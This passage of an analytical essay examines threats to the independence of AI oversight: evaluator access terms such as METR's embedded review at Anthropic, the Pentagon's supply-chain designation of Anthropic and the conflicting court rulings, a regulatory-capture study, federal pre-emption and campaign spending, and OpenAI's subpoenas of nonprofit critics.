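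METR had to bargain for terms like these. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access. Refusing company money probably helped METR, because it would have lost no income if the talks had failed.

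Other evaluators have weaker terms. At the lowest of Anthropic's three planned levels of access, evaluators need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has this level of access while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement with the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The table compares both with the systems in Gujarat and the auditors that companies promised to engage under September's White House accord.

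| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who admits | Who can end it | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | The plant | The regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The plant, on the regulator's orders | The regulator | The regulator |
| Resident bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator | The bank, as the law requires | The regulator | The regulator, which keeps most findings secret |
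| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, under its usual policy | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | METR, apart from redactions |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company, unless it agrees otherwise |

METR has better publication rights than a bank examiner but much less protection against removal. A bank can't remove an examiner for being difficult, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably stop inviting it. Anthropic would have to do so publicly, which discourages it from ending the arrangement during a dispute but not from letting it lapse quietly a year later. Anthropic could fix this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already approve some outside reviewers, the sole power to end METR's access.

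Bank supervision also shows that an evaluator can keep its position and still lose its independence. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in 2012. She said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's handling of conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. In 2009, an internal review of the New York Fed had found its staff too deferential to the banks they supervised. Supervisors rotate examiners partly because people who share an office for years tend to see each other's point of view. METR could also rotate its six examiners.

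Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part, though it relies on Anthropic for computers, desks and access. Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models, is a harder case. It owns no shares in Anthropic and is far too large to depend on it, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Accenture would lose business if a finding made those clients nervous.

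OpenAI also chose the four organisations it announced in November for its first embedded assessments. Both companies have let critics of their safety record do important work, so letting companies choose their own evaluators has not yet produced an obviously compliant group. In Gujarat, though, the problem built up over time as plants kept the auditors who suited them.

### Laws and pledges that require an audit

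Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, whose auditing arrangement comes closest to Gujarat's old system. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since set a deadline for hiring auditors, but this does not stop companies from choosing the most accommodating auditor.

A law could change that, depending on what it requires. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had money and access. The duty to publish would be an improvement on the accord. But the developer would still engage the evaluator, and the phrase "governments and industry" leaves open whether the money would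 come from a common fund or from the company under review.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, let the public report their misconduct, and restrict conflicts of interest. This would help remove dishonest auditors, but the Gujarat auditors reported false readings even though they needed official approval.

SB 813, in its original form, would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a certifier that lost its independence from the industry, a safeguard that the accord lacks. But developers could have chosen among the approved certifiers, which would have given each certifier a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. The legal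 protection would have strengthened that incentive by making a lenient certificate more valuable. Having the attorney general assign certifiers by lot and pay them from a common fund would have brought the bill much closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

American legislators have considered such a system for credit rating agencies. Investment banks choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. In May 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies instead, but the final law replaced that plan with a study, and the banks still choose their raters.

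## Cases where one pressure works through another

Some of the strongest pressure on AI oversight crosses sectors. A government can punish a company through its customers, and companies can weaken state regulators through Congress. A company can also burden a nonprofit that has never taken its money. In such cases, a safeguard may protect against the wrong source of pressure. For example, Anthropic's trust protects its directors from investors, but in early 2026 the company's most dangerous opponent was the Pentagon.

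### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave military users looser terms than other customers, and let them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. It always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human involvement. Both bans were only contractual promises, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used its models. While the bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

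That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before it would put Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* describes as traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

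Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said contained similar limits. In early March, Hegseth issued formal designations against Anthropic under two procurement laws.

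Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It thought Claude was too unreliable to kill without supervision, and a product's maker is well placed to judge its reliability. The surveillance ban rested on its view that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. That is a political judgement, which a company has less standing to make for the country, although any supplier may decline to sell.

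The government mainly objected to a private company having the final say. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either use and called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a poor reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll.

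The wider ban made the punishment severe. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trump and Hegseth turned a political dispute into a commercial one by making other companies choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

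### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on almost all claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
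| Position in early December | Designation set aside | Designation in force, request for a rehearing apparently undecided |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. The government's entire justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. The government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and that his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

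The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing military tasks. He read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals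 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts' accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. But Anthropic trains each new version, and training affects what a model will refuse to do, so the majority's fear had some basis. The same fear applies to every company that trains a model for the Pentagon, yet Hegseth designated only Anthropic, which had argued with him.

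For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted in November that the full court would probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

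Anthropic kept both bans, so the government did not override its judgement. The case concerned a usage policy rather than a governance body, but it matters to such bodies because a safety committee that proposes a similar limit now has to consider what a president might do to the company's other customers. The feud also affected the government's AI testing centre, where Collin Burns apparently lost the director's post because of it.

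Neither a trust nor special shares could have protected Anthropic here, because Trump and Hegseth did not need a vote in the company. Its best protections were its many other customers and its access to independent judges. A right to answer the accusation before the penalty took effect could also have helped. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit weakened that right by treating the missing steps as harmless, reasoning that they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Under that reasoning, the right gives the least protection when an official has firmly made up his mind.

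### Counting regulatory capture

Companies also put pressure on governments, usually with less publicity. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms they use, in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoiding the law, and shaping knowledge and public debate. The mechanisms range from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. The last group also includes governments repeating the industry's arguments, which comes closest to capture in the sense of a body sharing the interests of those it oversees.

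The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection their own group had made while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The researchers narrowed more than 24,000 search results to 181 relevant articles and sampled the 75 from those. Two people coded each article separately and then agreed on the final coding. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms.

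| | The group's own collection | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of a mechanism | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Articles mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles mentioning officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |

The difference between the columns shows how much the counts depend on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying seems common in a collection compiled by people interested in capture and almost absent from ordinary news reports. Neither figure measures how much lobbying occurs, since most of it never makes the news. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation.

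The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. Discussion probably removed many mistakes, but people outside the team might still have coded the articles differently.

More seriously, the list counts some conduct that is not capture. A company that ignores a privacy law may do so because it has failed to capture the regulator. A minister who says that regulation slows innovation may be repeating a lobbyist's argument or stating a long-held belief. The list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it does not justify the researchers' conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion would require evidence that officials changed a decision because of something a company did.

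The background section is also less precise than the coding. It says that Trump signed an order banning state regulation of AI, but no president can impose such a ban alone. It also describes technology companies' $1 million gifts to his inauguration fund as campaign contributions.

### Pre-emption and campaign money

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state law on the same subject. AI companies and their investors have campaigned for it because states have passed most American AI laws, including California's SB 53. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules in July 2025, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration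 considered onerous. Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by early December 2026.

There is a good argument for a single standard, because a company with 20 employees cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules and a model released in one state is available in all of them. But Congress could meet much of this concern by setting a minimum that states may exceed, or by replacing state rules with federal ones at least as strict. Pre-emption without a federal standard would remove the existing rules without replacing them. It would also weaken the state attorneys general, who obtained the concessions in OpenAI's restructuring that no federal agency had sought.

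The industry has also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate their advertising with candidates. Leading the Future, whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta put about $65 million into separate committees that focus on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes pre-empting state AI laws without strong federal rules to replace them. These figures date from early 2026, before most of the year's campaign spending.

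The split makes it hard to treat "the industry" as one donor with one aim. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people, arguing that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on large developers. Still, Anthropic is paying to influence its own regulation, and people who like the policy should judge its spending by the same standard as Meta's.

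Leading the Future supported candidates in both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections was not simply a defeat for it. Counting its winners would not measure its influence either, because committees like to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. A better test would be whether legislators in close races changed their positions after a committee threatened to oppose them. In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, as its first target. Such an announcement can deter other legislators long before anyone votes.

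Voters may not notice the campaign, since some of the committees' advertisements are about immigration or the cost of living and never mention AI. The winner knows who paid for the advertisements, but voters cannot easily reward or punish a position they have not heard about. Prompt disclosure of donors would help a little. The strongest protection for state regulators has been the Senate, which voted against the moratorium with 99 members opposed, most of whom had their own state's laws to defend.

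### Subpoenas instead of donations

In 2025 OpenAI put pressure on nonprofits it had not funded. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, it subpoenaed at least seven that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a small AI policy advocacy group. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for evidence that included his private messages about SB 53, which Encode supported.

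OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was funding or coordinating its critics. Kwon said subpoenas were a normal way to find out. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk had not funded them.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk, a competitor, was paying for supposedly independent criticism. A judge or a journalist would also want to know, and a group could have answered in a page. But the subpoenas also demanded messages about a state bill, which are much harder to connect with Musk's lawsuit. Those demands are the best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than an answer about funding, though litigation lawyers often ask for too much and expect to negotiate. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly said the subpoenas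 did not look good.

A subpoena can weaken a watchdog even if nobody intends it to. If a group that spends $500,000 a year has to pay a lawyer $50,000, it loses about five weeks' budget. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in $50,000 in less than half a minute. The head of The Midas Project said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Without insurance, a small watchdog may hesitate to publish anything a company could sue over.

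OpenAI needed a court's authority to make these demands, so the relevant safeguards are legal. Federal rules require lawyers to avoid placing an undue burden on people outside a lawsuit, and a judge can narrow or cancel a subpoena. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights group from having to give the state its membership list. But a group has to hire a lawyer to use either protection, so a shared legal defence fund, funded before any dispute starts, would help more than a limit on how much one donor may give.

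### One problem or three

These cases suggest that the pressures on oversight from competition and investors, elections and budgets, and donors may all be one problem, in which a body depends on something that someone else controls. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued more generally in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. That dependence grows with how much the weaker party wants something and shrinks with how easily it can get it elsewhere. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978).

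| Case | Who applied the pressure | Through whom | On whom | What the target depended on | Relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Trump and Hegseth | Defence contractors | Anthropic | Customers | Courts, and a hearing before the penalty |
| Pre-emption | AI companies and investors | Congress and the president | State legislatures and attorneys general | Legal authority | A federal minimum that states may exceed |
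| Subpoenas | OpenAI | A federal court | Nonprofit critics | Money, staff time and insurance | Limits on subpoenas, and a legal defence fund |

Emerson's account explains several things that the three categories miss. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers, and Hegseth tried to take some of them away with his wider ban. A firm with one government client would probably have given in quickly. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's directors in 2023, who depended on their staff, and to a watchdog that depends on a single large donor. A governance body can use this account by listing everything it could not replace within a year and finding out who controls it.

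The account becomes weaker as its definition of a resource gets broader. OpenAI gave the nonprofits nothing that it could take away. If being left alone counts as a resource they depended on, then any harm counts as the loss of a resource, and no case could contradict the account. It also explains little about persuasion, because an official who sincerely comes to believe a company's arguments may not depend on the company for anything.

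A more important objection is that voters, investors and donors do not have equal rights to interfere. If Congress halves an institute's budget after an open debate, it uses a power that belongs to citizens, who can reverse the decision at the next election. Investors have put their own money at risk on agreed terms. Donors may spend their money as they like, but nobody elected them to decide which AI companies are monitored. A theory that treats all three as suppliers of resources doesn't help anyone judge who should win a dispute, even if it can predict the winner.

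The difference also affects which safeguards are fair. People who bought Anthropic's public shares could read beforehand that they would have no vote on most directors, so they have little reason to complain. Future voters have not agreed to an agency's protections, which is a reason to leave a legislature some way to close even a well-protected agency. Donors can commit themselves for the length of a grant, but nobody can make them give another. So although the three categories are a poor guide to where the next threat will come from, they are worth keeping for deciding how much protection a body should have against each group.

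### When safeguards conflict

Protecting a body from one group often gives another group more power over it. At Anthropic, the founders' special share protects the company's governance from investors but gives the founders more power. A rule that let public shareholders outvote the founders on safety would correct this, but it would also expose safety decisions to shareholders' concerns about the share price.

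Nonprofits face a similar choice when they refuse money to stay independent. Imagine an evaluator that receives $3 million a year from a government, $3 million from AI companies, $3 million from one foundation and $1 million from small donors. If it turns down the government's and the companies' money, nobody it tests can threaten its budget, but the foundation's share of that budget rises from 30 to 75 per cent. The evaluator might be safer keeping the government's money if a statute fixed the amount for several years and gave the minister no say in the results.

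A published list of donors helps readers judge a watchdog's reports, but a hostile company or government can also use it to choose whom to subpoena or investigate. Large foundations can bear this risk better than individuals, so a watchdog could name every donor above a certain amount and keep smaller donors' names private.

Pre-emption creates the most serious conflict for public bodies. Members of Congress who want a strong federal regulator may have to offer the industry an end to state laws in return for its support. If they succeed, one well-funded agency will replace many weaker ones. But since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss that agency's leaders at will, and no state would have the authority to step in. A federal minimum that states may exceed would lose some of the industry's support but keep state regulators in place.

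Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involves this kind of conflict. The right to refuse a contract protects a company's safety limits from politicians, but it also lets the managers of a few companies decide what a military may do with an important technology. Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous killing into law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude both, whichever company won the contract, and voters could change the limits if they disagreed.
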